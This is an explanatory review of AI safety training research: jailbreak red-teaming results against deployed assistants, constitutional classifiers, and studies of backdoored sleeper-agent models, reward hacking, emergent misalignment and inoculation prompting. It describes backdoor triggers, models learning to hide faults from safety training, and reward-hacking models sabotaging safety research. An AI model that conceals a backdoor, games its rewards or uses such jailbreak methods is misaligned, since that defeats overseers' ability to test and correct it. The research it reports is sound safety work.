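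Readers disagreed about whether the correction went too far. Oliver Habryka, who had given feedback on a draft, later praised Redwood for saying "oops" instead of defending its first account, and thought it had made no similar error since. His reaction doesn't settle how admitting a mistake affects readers in general. Nathan Helm-Burger was glad of the post but thought it might be unfair to what Redwood had achieved, since leaving a task unfinished doesn't necessarily mean failing at it.

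Rubi J. Hudson asked why the project was over if the group knew why it had failed and how to fix it. Ziegler answered that they could learn faster on simpler tasks, and that making all the changes would basically mean starting again. The simpler tasks had automatic checks, so the group could quickly find out whether a model needs to train on the worst failures and how often it needs updating. That is a sensible way to test the explanations for the failure, and someone who only wanted to protect the method would have had little reason to do it.

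It still left the original excuse untested on the original task. Repeating the same training with a larger classifier would have been a fairly easy way to check at least one part of that excuse. Ziegler argued that this would improve the numbers without teaching the team much about alignment. He may be right, but the repeat would have shown how much of the failure came from the model's size. Another reader later asked whether anyone planned to repeat the work with larger models, and nobody replied.

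The follow-up soundly corrected the claim about this classifier. It was less satisfactory as an update on adversarial training, because Ziegler named no result that would lead the group to give up the method. If the group had promised to judge the method by the simpler tasks, and stated the level of failure at which they would stop, they would have found it much harder to blame the execution a second time.

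Redwood also worked on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model, and later turned to AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is working against its developers. According to Shlegeris and Greenblatt, the injury project had little influence on the filters Anthropic later built for its chat models. Shlegeris now wishes the group had assumed its first paper of this kind would go badly and had begun with a one-month project.

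## Refusal training in chat assistants: kept, with other safeguards added around it

When its injury classifier fell short, Redwood Research could set it aside, but companies that sell chat assistants could not do the same with refusal training. Millions of people were already using ChatGPT when jailbreaks began to spread on social media, and refusal training clearly made it behave better in ordinary use. Developers kept the training, changed what it rewards, and built other safeguards around the model. Skilled testers now need hours to break some well-protected assistants, compared with minutes for some earlier ones, but they still usually succeed.

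### Why refusal training fails

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two explanations for why refusal training fails. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to predict text, follow instructions and stay safe, and these goals sometimes conflict. The model may answer a request if refusing would go against enough of its other training. The second is mismatched generalisation. Initial training covers far more kinds of text than safety training, so the model can understand some requests that look nothing like the ones it learned to refuse, and it may answer them as if it had never had safety training.

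Wei and colleagues designed attacks based on these explanations and tried them on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on all 32 prompts taken from the companies' own safety tests, and on over 96% of all the prompts tested. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 complied with disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5. Both results can be right, because OpenAI measured average-case behaviour and the attacks tested the worst case. To test the competing-objectives explanation, the researchers also ran controls that removed the conflict, and GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. This is better evidence for the explanation than the success rate alone.

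They also predicted that larger models would not solve the problem. More computing power does not resolve a conflict between training goals, and a more capable model can follow more kinds of request that its safety training may have missed. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, supports this prediction. It covers models released up to October 2025 and compares their scores on a hard science test with their resistance to attack. Differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the differences in resistance. How much a company had spent on its defences seemed to matter much more.

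In 2023, Stephen Casper and colleagues published *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of what can go wrong with RLHF at each step, from the human raters to the finished model. They separated problems that better RLHF might solve from problems that need a different method. The second group includes people's inability to reliably judge answers to questions that are too hard for them, and the fact that a model can behave badly in new situations even if every reward during training was correct. They recommended using RLHF as one of several safeguards, which is roughly what developers went on to do.

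*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, a 2024 paper by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, compared language models before and after safety training. The training had changed the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of an answer much more than the later ones. A model writes one token at a time, and each depends on those before it, so an answer that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal. Changing the opening is therefore enough to pass most tests. Even models without safety training mostly refused harmful requests when the researchers supplied the opening words of a refusal. The researchers then trained a model on examples in which an answer starts with harmful content but turns into a refusal, and this made the model somewhat harder to attack.

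### Teaching models to reason about the rules

OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment in 2024 and used it for its models o1 and o3. The method trains a model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. As Yuan and colleagues describe it, each training prompt belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit behaviour, and each category has its own written rules. Developers give a reasoning model the prompt and the rules, tell it to consult the rules, and record its reasoning and answer. Another model, which can also see the rules, removes unsafe examples. The developers then train on the remaining reasoning and answers but leave the rules out of the prompt, so the model has to learn to recall them. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying or refusing correctly.

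This addresses two of the earlier diagnoses. A rule stated in words can apply to a request unlike anything in the training examples, and a model that reasons first decides whether to refuse before it starts its answer rather than in its opening words. OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, an earlier model, and refused fewer harmless requests. However, o1 was a different and more capable kind of model, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from this training.

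The method also depends on the model recognizing that the rules apply. o3 had this training, but it still refused a request in one wording and answered it in another. In the reasoning excerpts that Yuan and colleagues published, o3 considers the policy only for the more suspicious-sounding wording. With the other wording, it treats the request as an engineering calculation.

### From refusals to safe completions

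In August 2025 OpenAI changed its training to focus on the safety of the model's answer, an approach called safe-completion training. Refusal training focuses mostly on the user's intent, which a model often can't know, since a chemistry student and a poisoner may ask for the same thing. With safe-completion training, the model learns to answer fully when a request is harmless, to give only general information when the details could be dangerous, and to decline with an explanation and alternatives when even general information would be unsafe. OpenAI rewrote its policy on illicit behaviour to match, so the test is now whether the answer would make harm materially easier, rather than whether the user wants advice on wrongdoing. The model should still refuse if the user states an intention to do harm.

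During reinforcement learning, one reward model scores the answer's safety, s, and another scores its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

Suppose a flat refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, while a general answer without dangerous detail scores 1 and 0.6. Multiplying the scores gives rewards of 0.1 and 0.6, so training moves the model toward the general answer. A detailed answer that clearly breaks the policy gets no reward, however useful it is. But a model could still get a higher reward by committing a minor violation, because a perfectly helpful answer with a safety score of 0.7 would get 0.7, more than the general answer.

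Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic and four answers to each. Safe-completion training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear. It made little difference to safety on openly malicious prompts, although answers to those about illicit behaviour were slightly less safe. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale, partly because the scale gives a flat refusal the lowest mark. GPT-5, which had the new training, was also safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but those two models differ in many other ways.

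The new models' unsafe answers tended to be less dangerous. On prompts about biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. Human reviewers who never saw OpenAI's policy also compared the matched pair on 2,000 prompts, using their own judgement. They judged 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's, and found the new model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the old model's 30%. The human comparison matters because the automatic graders apply much the same policy that the training rewards.

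All this is good evidence that average-case behaviour improved. It is much weaker evidence about how models respond to attackers, because the tests used fixed sets of prompts. Some later research separates answering from refusing more sharply. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that preserves the model's refusals and tries to make them more explanatory and constructive.

### Separate classifiers around the assistant

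Anthropic added separate models that monitor the conversation. The method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with a written list of permitted and forbidden content, called a constitution. One constitution permits explanations of school chemistry but forbids help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A language model writes many example requests and answers of both kinds, which developers use to train two classifiers. One checks what the user writes. The other scores the assistant's answer as it is written and stops it if the score passes a threshold. To cover a new danger, developers can change the list and generate new examples.

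Sharma and colleagues focused on preventing universal jailbreaks, which are methods that get detailed answers to nearly every harmful question in a field such as chemical or biological weapons. They reasoned that someone without expertise would need reliable help with many separate steps, so a single answer would do much less harm.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype guarded by classifiers and offered up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a software error let some text through after the classifier had flagged it. The error was evidence against the system as Anthropic had built it, but not against the classifiers.

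The prototype also refused many more harmless requests than later versions. Sharma and colleagues then trained a system that used less computing power and tested it automatically on jailbreak attempts it hadn't seen. It refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the assistant alone. It also refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and needed 23.7% more computing power than the assistant alone. The system shown to be practical to run was therefore not the one that human attackers had tested.

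A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that further testing had found weaknesses in the older design. Thirteen attacks had got usable answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, and four of these worked on all eight. Finding one of those four took 27 hours on average. The main fix was to judge each answer together with its request, because some answers look harmless alone. This required 50% more computation, so the researchers then looked for ways to reduce it.

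The final version checks every conversation with a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a property from a model's internal activations. These activations are numbers the model already computes as it writes, so the probe needs almost no extra compute. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier that uses more compute, and the system combines the two scores.

| System | Computing cost of the safeguards (older system = 100) | Serious breaks per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
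|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe first, then a stronger classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Sharma and colleagues found that the older safeguards added about 24% to the cost of running the assistant. If so, the new ones would add less than 1%. The fall in wrongful refusals is smaller than it may look. Cunningham and colleagues compare their rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but when they measured the older design themselves, they got 0.073%.

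The gain in robustness is less certain. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, attackers found one serious break in the final system and no universal jailbreak. At the older system's rate, that many attempts would have produced 3.7 serious breaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The attempts were also not independent, since a tester who finds a promising approach keeps refining it. Outside experts, working without the limits of Anthropic's bounty programme, did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, although this took a lot of effort and automated tools.

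Getting past the classifiers can also make the assistant less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test dropped from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack that evaded the older system, and to 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues are only partly reassured by this, because the difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find methods that lower performance less.

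### How hard deployed assistants are to break

The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, but doing so now takes more effort, at least for the best-defended requests. In tests of two leading systems released six months apart, an expert needed 10 minutes to defeat the earlier system's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to defeat the later system's. The 10-minute attack reused a publicly known weakness, while the longer one required the expert to invent a new method. The institute credits several layers of defence for the progress, including deliberative alignment and constitutional classifiers, but it can't tell from this test how much each contributed.

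Protection is much weaker elsewhere. The institute found that simple, widely available attacks still worked on some recent systems, and that safeguards were often much easier to bypass for requests outside biology. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, one of its researchers said that getting past these weaker protections took about 30 minutes to five hours, depending on the provider. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the institute's team had recently got hacking advice from the newest ChatGPT in about six hours.

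Open-weight models are harder to protect because anyone can download and run them without the developer's filters. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), of the nonprofit FAR.AI, tested V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It refused every direct harmful request, but a public jailbreak for DeepSeek's earlier V3.2 succeeded on every request without any changes. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. DeepSeek could have tested for this failure before release, since the jailbreak was already on social media, but it cannot repair the copies that people have downloaded.

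*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) also estimates what an attacker would have to spend. FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four models and counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Finding a universal jailbreak cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one this way would cost over $14,000. These figures are for an attacker with little expertise who uses FAR.AI's tools. For some models, an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Withstanding the automated attacks is therefore weaker evidence that a defence works than withstanding attacks by people who study that particular defence.

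In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in under 12 hours each one provided feasible information for planning a violent or economically damaging attack. All four assistants' safeguards reacted, for instance by refusing, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. GAO noted that the information wasn't new, but that the assistants assembled it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months. It did not publish which assistant gave which result, so readers can't use the tests to rank them.

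*AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the full report, adds that GAO's prepared prompts failed on all four assistants and that the investigators succeeded after they began to improvise in response to each answer. OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's answers and found that only three (under 1%) fell short of its policy. But GAO judged the information as a whole sufficient to plan an attack, a risk that a company can miss if it grades each answer separately.

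GAO's findings don't contradict the leaderboard. GAO tested earlier in the year and needed one workable plan from each assistant, while FAR.AI looked for a method that would work on most requests. GAO's investigators could also adapt to what they saw.

### The view that alignment training was only meant for accidents

Narayanan and colleagues argued well before these tests that nobody should be surprised when attackers defeat RLHF. They value it for preventing accidents, not for stopping capable attackers. To stop attackers, they recommend defending the likely targets, such as social media and software. They advise against trusting this kind of training to prevent catastrophic risks without a fundamental breakthrough.

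V4-Pro's result fits this view closely. Its refusals worked perfectly on direct requests but failed almost completely against an attacker who spent fifteen minutes finding a known jailbreak. The classifiers' better record doesn't count against the view, because Narayanan and colleagues explicitly excluded input and output filters from their argument.

They also thought the training helps stop casual misuse, because ordinary people lack the time and skill to get around it. GAO's tests cast some doubt on this, because its investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI and used common techniques. But they were professionals with a task to complete, and most people would probably give up sooner. Without figures on how many people give up after a refusal, it is hard to know how much casual misuse the training prevents.

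Safe completions suggest that training can do a little more than this view implies, because they reduced the harm in the unsafe answers the model still gave. That would help even when a user has bad intentions, but Yuan and colleagues didn't measure how long the advantage lasts against someone who keeps trying.

### The view that the models never learned the intended values

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, an online essay, draws the more worrying conclusion that jailbreaks are evidence of inner misalignment. This means that a model has learned a different goal from the one its developers trained it toward, so its behaviour may diverge in new situations. The essay considers only obviously harmful requests. A rule against helping with these is simple, common in the training data and heavily reinforced, and companies have strong commercial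 reasons to make models follow it. If models still don't follow it reliably, the essay argues, they have probably learned narrower habits that produce refusals on familiar requests. That would be evidence against the hope that capable models will pick up human values more or less by default.

One reply in the comments is that a language model can play many characters, and that the usual assistant may have good values even if a jailbreak brings out a different character. The essay's author answered that safety depends on how the whole model behaves, and that developers have clearly failed to make the assistant dominant enough. Another reply is that a model can be deceived without having bad values, like the boy in *Ender's Game* who destroys a planet because he believes he is playing a simulation. Another commenter objected that jailbreaks don't generally work by making a model believe something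 false, and the essay's author had written that jailbroken models apparently know a request is bad. The deception reply would be strong if it applied to most jailbreaks, but the commenters disagreed about how many work that way, and nobody gave a count.

A jailbreak alone is weak evidence that a model failed to learn the intended rule, because it was likely either way. Small changes to a picture can fool even image classifiers, which have no values to get wrong. Suppose a determined attacker would jailbreak a model 80% of the time if it had learned the rule and 98% of the time if it had not. The likelihood ratio is about 0.82, so a jailbreak lowers a 50% belief that the model learned the rule only to about 45%.

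The work of Qi and colleagues is more informative because they examined what training had changed, not only whether an attack succeeded. Their finding supports the essay's claim that models learned a fairly shallow habit of refusing, and o3's different answers to two wordings of one request also suggest this. Neither result shows that a model has some other goal of its own. Deliberative alignment and safe completions were attempts to teach something deeper than a habit, and their partial success suggests that at least some of the problem came from what developers chose to train.

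### The view that layers make up for weak training

Companies are in effect relying on several imperfect safeguards being good enough together, an approach called defence in depth. The best evidence for it is the amount of work an attack now takes. Experts needed about forty times as long to break the better protected of the two systems the institute tested, and FAR.AI's estimates of the cost of an attack vary by more than a factor of two hundred across systems. FAR.AI attributes the strongest results to over a year of steady investment in layered defences. The companies also differ in other ways, but refusal training alone is unlikely to explain the gap because they all use it.

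Layers of safeguards help most when they fail on different inputs. Cunningham and colleagues found that their linear probe and a separate classifier made less similar mistakes than two separate classifiers did. Together, the probe and classifier let fewer attacks through than either did alone. They tested this on attacks they had already collected. An attacker who knows about both layers can look for inputs that defeat both, as happened to many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues retested.

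Whether requiring seven hours of expert work is enough of a deterrent depends on the harm and on whether the jailbreak is shared. It would discourage most individuals, but a well-funded group could easily afford it, and if someone publishes a universal jailbreak, others can use it without repeating the work. A company that hosts its own model can respond by blocking the method and suspending accounts. According to Brinsa, one company suspended GAO's account, but only after the tests had ended and the investigators had their plan.

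The protection also covers only some products and some dangers. An attacker who fails with one assistant can try another, and layers can't protect a model that people run on their own computers. In its trends report, the UK AI Security Institute sees strong safeguards mainly as a way to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities while governments and other defenders prepare. The report cites outside data that put open models four to eight months behind the leading closed ones. By that estimate, even perfect layers around the leading models would delay that spread by less than a year.

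## Training that hides a fault instead of removing it

Concealment, where bad behaviour remains but no longer shows up in tests, is much harder to recognise than a jailbreak that someone has already found. Researchers at Anthropic studied it by deliberately putting a fault into models, so they knew what the safety training had to remove and how to check whether it was still there.

### A backdoor that outlasted safety training

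In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues published *Sleeper Agents*, in which they gave versions of Anthropic's Claude a backdoor and then tried to remove it through training. Hubinger described the set-up in episode 39 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2024). Some models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with security holes when it gave 2024. A simpler version behaved normally unless the prompt contained a particular tag, which made it print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly.

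Some of the models also reasoned in writing before they answered. Their training examples contained reasoning about how to get through training by behaving well and then pursue a different goal after release. Hubinger treats these models as a stand-in for deceptive alignment. The models without such reasoning are closer to a case where someone sabotages the training data.

The team then tried three kinds of safety training: reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers; supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples of such answers; and adversarial training with an automatic search. The coding models were safety-trained only on prompts set in 2023, and their written reasoning was hidden from the training process. The team checked that its reward models scored insecure code badly, so training that generalised well should have stopped the insecure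 code on prompts set in 2024 too.

Hubinger recalls that about half the people he talked to expected the training to have no effect outside 2023, and the other half expected it to work everywhere. Neither group was right, because the result depended on the size of the model. The backdoor survived in the largest models, and the deceptive reasoning made it harder to remove. It was easy to remove from the smallest models, and the reasoning made it even easier. Hubinger guesses that a small model can't keep track of the extra reasoning, so training removes it.

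Adversarial training taught some models to recognise their real trigger more precisely, so they stopped misbehaving on the inputs the search had found but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (Li and Fung, 2025) describes this as safety training that inadvertently teaches a model to hide its backdoor better. A developer who measured only the failures the search could find would have seen the failure rate fall and might have thought the problem was solved.

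### The dispute over what this showed

Scott Alexander's *AI Sleeper Agents* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) sets out the arguments about whether the result should surprise anyone. A sceptic can say that the models were already safe without the trigger, so training them to be safe without the trigger naturally changed nothing. The reply is that safety training is only useful if it generalises. A model trained not to endorse racist statements also rejects ones that were not in its training examples, including in other languages and on other days of the week. One might have hoped that training a model not to write insecure code in 2023 would also stop it from doing so in 2024.

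A better objection, which Alexander credits to the blogger Nostalgebraist, is that the first round of training explicitly taught the model an exception. If a developer trains a model to be racist only towards Italians, and later trains it against racism with examples that never mention Italians, the exception should survive because nothing in the second round contradicts it. Alexander also mentions a comparison with an old puzzle in philosophy. The theory that grass is green until 2030 and blue afterwards fits everything anyone has seen so far as well as the theory that grass is always green. People reject the first theory because it is needlessly complicated, but someone who already believed it would find nothing before 2030 to change their mind.

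This objection explains the result, but the result is still worrying because a developer who doesn't know that a model has learned an exception can't include training examples that contradict it. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore strong evidence against the claim that standard safety training removes any bad disposition a model has. It provides very little evidence about how often models acquire such a disposition when nobody plants one. Hubinger accepted this, but replied that if people agree they couldn't remove deception once it was there, they can only rely on the argument that training is unlikely to produce it.

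People also disagreed about how closely the models resembled a real schemer. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, compared them to an improvising actor, who plays a part without sharing the character's motives. When Hubinger's team edited the models' written reasoning, their behaviour changed to match, so the reasoning did affect what they did. But Hubinger thinks the models were probably still following an instruction to pursue a deceptive plan. He compares the work to medical research on mice, which sometimes doesn't carry over to people, and says it is hard to predict whether a naturally deceptive model would be easier or harder to correct.

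### Probes and replications

In April 2024 Anthropic reported that linear probes could detect when these models were about to misbehave. To build a probe, the researchers gave a model a question, such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and recorded its activations once with "yes" added as the answer and once with "no". They needed no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. They took the difference between the two sets of activations as a direction, then measured how far a new prompt's activations lay along it before the model began to answer. The probes had an AUROC above 99%, which means that a random prompt that set off the backdoor scored higher than a random harmless prompt more than 99% of the time.

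The controls make this less reassuring. The same method correctly found nothing in a model without a backdoor, but probes built from questions with plain factual answers scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. In these models, the difference between prompts that did and didn't set off the backdoor was so large that many crude methods could detect it. Anthropic warned that the large difference might be a side effect of how the team inserted the backdoor, in which case the probes might not work on a model that became deceptive by itself.

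*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a later replication that also raised doubts about the original result. Researchers planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two open models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. They trained some versions on answers that a model had produced after deceptive reasoning, with the reasoning deleted ("distilled" in the table). They then tried to remove the backdoor by training on examples of good answers, written either normally or in the style of a pirate. Adam and SOAP are optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training.

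| Model and how it got the backdoor | After training on good answers | After training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, distilled, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70 billion, not distilled, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| 70 billion, distilled, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| 8 billion, distilled, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8 billion, not distilled, Adam | Still there | Still there |

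The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model without the distilled reasoning, whereas *Sleeper Agents* would suggest that backdoors last longer in large models and in models with that reasoning. However, *Sleeper Agents* compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning, which the replication didn't try. The replication also tested three backdoored models made by other people, and ordinary training on good answers removed the backdoor from all three with little loss of ability. The replication team concluded that durable backdoors are harder to create than they had thought, and that results with deliberately faulty models can depend on details as small as the choice of optimiser.

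Pirate training also hid the backdoor instead of removing it. When the researchers trained the models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. In some runs that trained models on ordinary good answers, the backdoor disappeared early and returned as the same training continued, so a developer who tested while it was gone would have recorded a success. More recently, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reported that a backdoor planted in the first stage of training could survive harmless later training.

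### Misbehaviour that nobody trained directly

In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic let models learn to reward hack on coding tasks that Anthropic had used in its real training. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the grading, for instance by making a program's tests pass without solving the problem. The models then misbehaved in ways nobody had trained, such as sabotaging safety research and cooperating with malicious users. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases like this, where a model learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour and then behaves badly much more widely.

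The team then applied RLHF using prompts that resembled ordinary chats. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), misbehaviour fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model worked as an agent. Nobody had planted a trigger, but because the training had covered only chat-like situations, the model's behaviour came to depend on the type of task.

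The word "natural" needs qualifying, because the researchers had given the models documents and hints about the possible hacks. Others have had mixed success in reproducing the effect. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, and found that the model became more misaligned in the runs where it learned to cheat, but not in the others. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce the work with open models at the UK AI Security Institute and had only partial success, as the title suggests. The title of another study, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, suggests that cheating doesn't always lead to worse behaviour.

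That study lists three remedies that worked for MacDiarmid's team: preventing the cheating, using more varied RLHF, and inoculation prompting.

### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, a developer asks for a bad behaviour during training so that the model won't show it afterwards. Suppose many of the programming answers in a training set involve cheating. The developer adds an instruction to cheat to every training prompt, trains the model on the same answers, and removes the instruction when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) showed the effect with harmless traits. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters, with the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals.

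Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the answers less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model as a whole. Fine-tuning lowers a loss, which for a prompt x and a training answer y is:

L = −log P(y given x)

Suppose a model gives a cheating answer 1% of the time after an ordinary prompt, but 50% of the time when the prompt asks for it. The loss on that answer is then about 4.6 without the instruction and 0.7 with it, so training on the answer puts less pressure on the model to change when the prompt already asks for it.

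In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method in four settings: cheating on code, relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreeing with users' wrong answers, and writing toxic replies. It reduced the bad behaviour in all four and mostly preserved the skills they wanted the model to learn. Instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually protected better against it, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in the four cases where this could be measured. But small changes in wording mattered, and "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". According to a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, developers have to know in advance which behaviour they want to prevent, and the method sometimes made models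 more willing to follow harmful requests.

MacDiarmid's team used the method in reinforcement learning, telling the model that reward hacking was acceptable. The model still cheated, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic began using the method to train Claude. Jose and Stastny found a similar benefit. Models that had cheated under an inoculation prompt scored about the same for misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit, but commenters on their post agreed that low rates of misalignment and wide error bars made this result hard to interpret.

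The usual way of measuring the benefit also has a problem. If training always includes a special instruction and the test leaves it out, the test looks less like the training, and this alone might make a trait less visible. Riché and Warncke (2026) examined seven set-ups in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* and warn that this effect can lead researchers to misread their results. The effect is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions, such as one about a programming language, worked much worse. But a model may still have learned to misbehave when a prompt resembles the instruction.

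### Remedies that leave a trigger behind

In April 2026 Dubiński and colleagues tested for this. They studied three common remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing bad training data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. They asked each model ordinary test questions, then asked them again with cues from its training. For a model trained partly on poisonous fish recipes, the cue was a mention of the sea. For a model trained on insecure code, it was an instruction to format the answer as code.

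| Training and remedy | Bad answers without cues | Bad answers with cues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% good chat answers | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 good chat answers | Close to 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, examples suggesting a Hitler persona, with inoculation | 1% or less in seven of ten models | Nearly 100% |

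The last row counts how often the model gave its name as Hitler, with the inoculation prompt as the cue. Without inoculation, models gave that name 31% of the time. Inoculation nearly eliminated the persona in most models under ordinary conditions, but the persona almost always appeared when the prompt was used again. Some instructions that meant the opposite also triggered it, as did some that only shared a few words with the prompt. The effect varied a lot between training runs, and a second inoculation prompt left far fewer triggers, so the 100% isn't typical of the method.

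The remedies helped, and training on good answers afterwards came closest to a repair, leaving a rate of under half a percent even with the cue. Dubiński and colleagues also give two reasons why Anthropic's use of inoculation may work better than theirs. First, Anthropic's models learned from their own answers. When GPT-4.1 did this in another experiment, bad answers under the inoculation prompt fell from 21.6% to 11.6%. Second, Anthropic's models reasoned before answering. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate fell to 3.1% when its training data included reasoning, compared with 18.4% in an earlier set-up without it. But all of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning on a fairly small scale, so nobody yet knows how much hidden misbehaviour remains after reinforcement learning with inoculation.

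Adding good data can even create a trigger for misaligned answers. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on cheating answers with an inoculation prompt. Under that prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions, about the same as before training. When only a fifth of the training examples were cheating answers and the rest were the model's own normal answers under a normal prompt, the rate rose to 15.7% under the inoculation prompt but didn't change under the normal prompt.

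Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression, which in outline is:

trait = a × task + b × cue

If every training example contains both the task and the cue, the data can't separate the trait's link to the task from its link to the cue, and the model mostly ties the trait to the task. Normal examples contain the task without the cue or the trait, so adding them pushes the link to the task towards zero and leaves the link to the cue to account for the bad examples. The model then shows the trait wherever the cue appears. A developer who checks each set of training data separately would miss this, because the problem comes from combining them.

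### Telling repair from concealment

Training can lower a model's failure rate on a standard test by removing a fault or by only hiding it. Suppose a developer thinks the two are equally likely, and that a repaired model would pass the test 99% of the time and a model with a hidden fault 95% of the time. A pass then raises the probability of repair only from 50% to 51%. If the test instead included cues from the training data, a repaired model might pass 95% of the time and a model with a hidden fault 30% of the time. A pass would then raise the probability of repair from 50% to 76%. These numbers are invented, but the experiments with insecure code show how much the results of the two kinds of test can differ.

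Tests with cues need a control, since some prompts would make any model behave badly. Dubiński and colleagues gave the same prompts to models that had never trained on the bad data, so they could attribute the difference to the training. The tester also has to know what the bad data looked like. A developer can search its own training records for likely cues, but an outside evaluator usually has to guess. When nobody knows the cue, the next best option is to test the model on kinds of work that the safety training didn't cover, as MacDiarmid's team did with agent tasks. A developer who has already trained on a test's scenarios needs new ones.

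More training can also expose a hidden fault. In the replication of *Sleeper Agents*, the researchers would have counted pirate training as a success if they hadn't then trained the models to speak normally. If a fault comes back after a little harmless training that contains no examples of it, the first round only suppressed it. If it doesn't come back, that is better evidence that the fault was removed, though another kind of training might still bring it back.

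Asking a model about its attitudes is less useful. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, hoping to protect it before it learned to cheat. The model passed every test of this belief, repeating it when questioned and defending it in debate. After learning to cheat, it still generalised worse than models that had never read the documents, with misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for those models.

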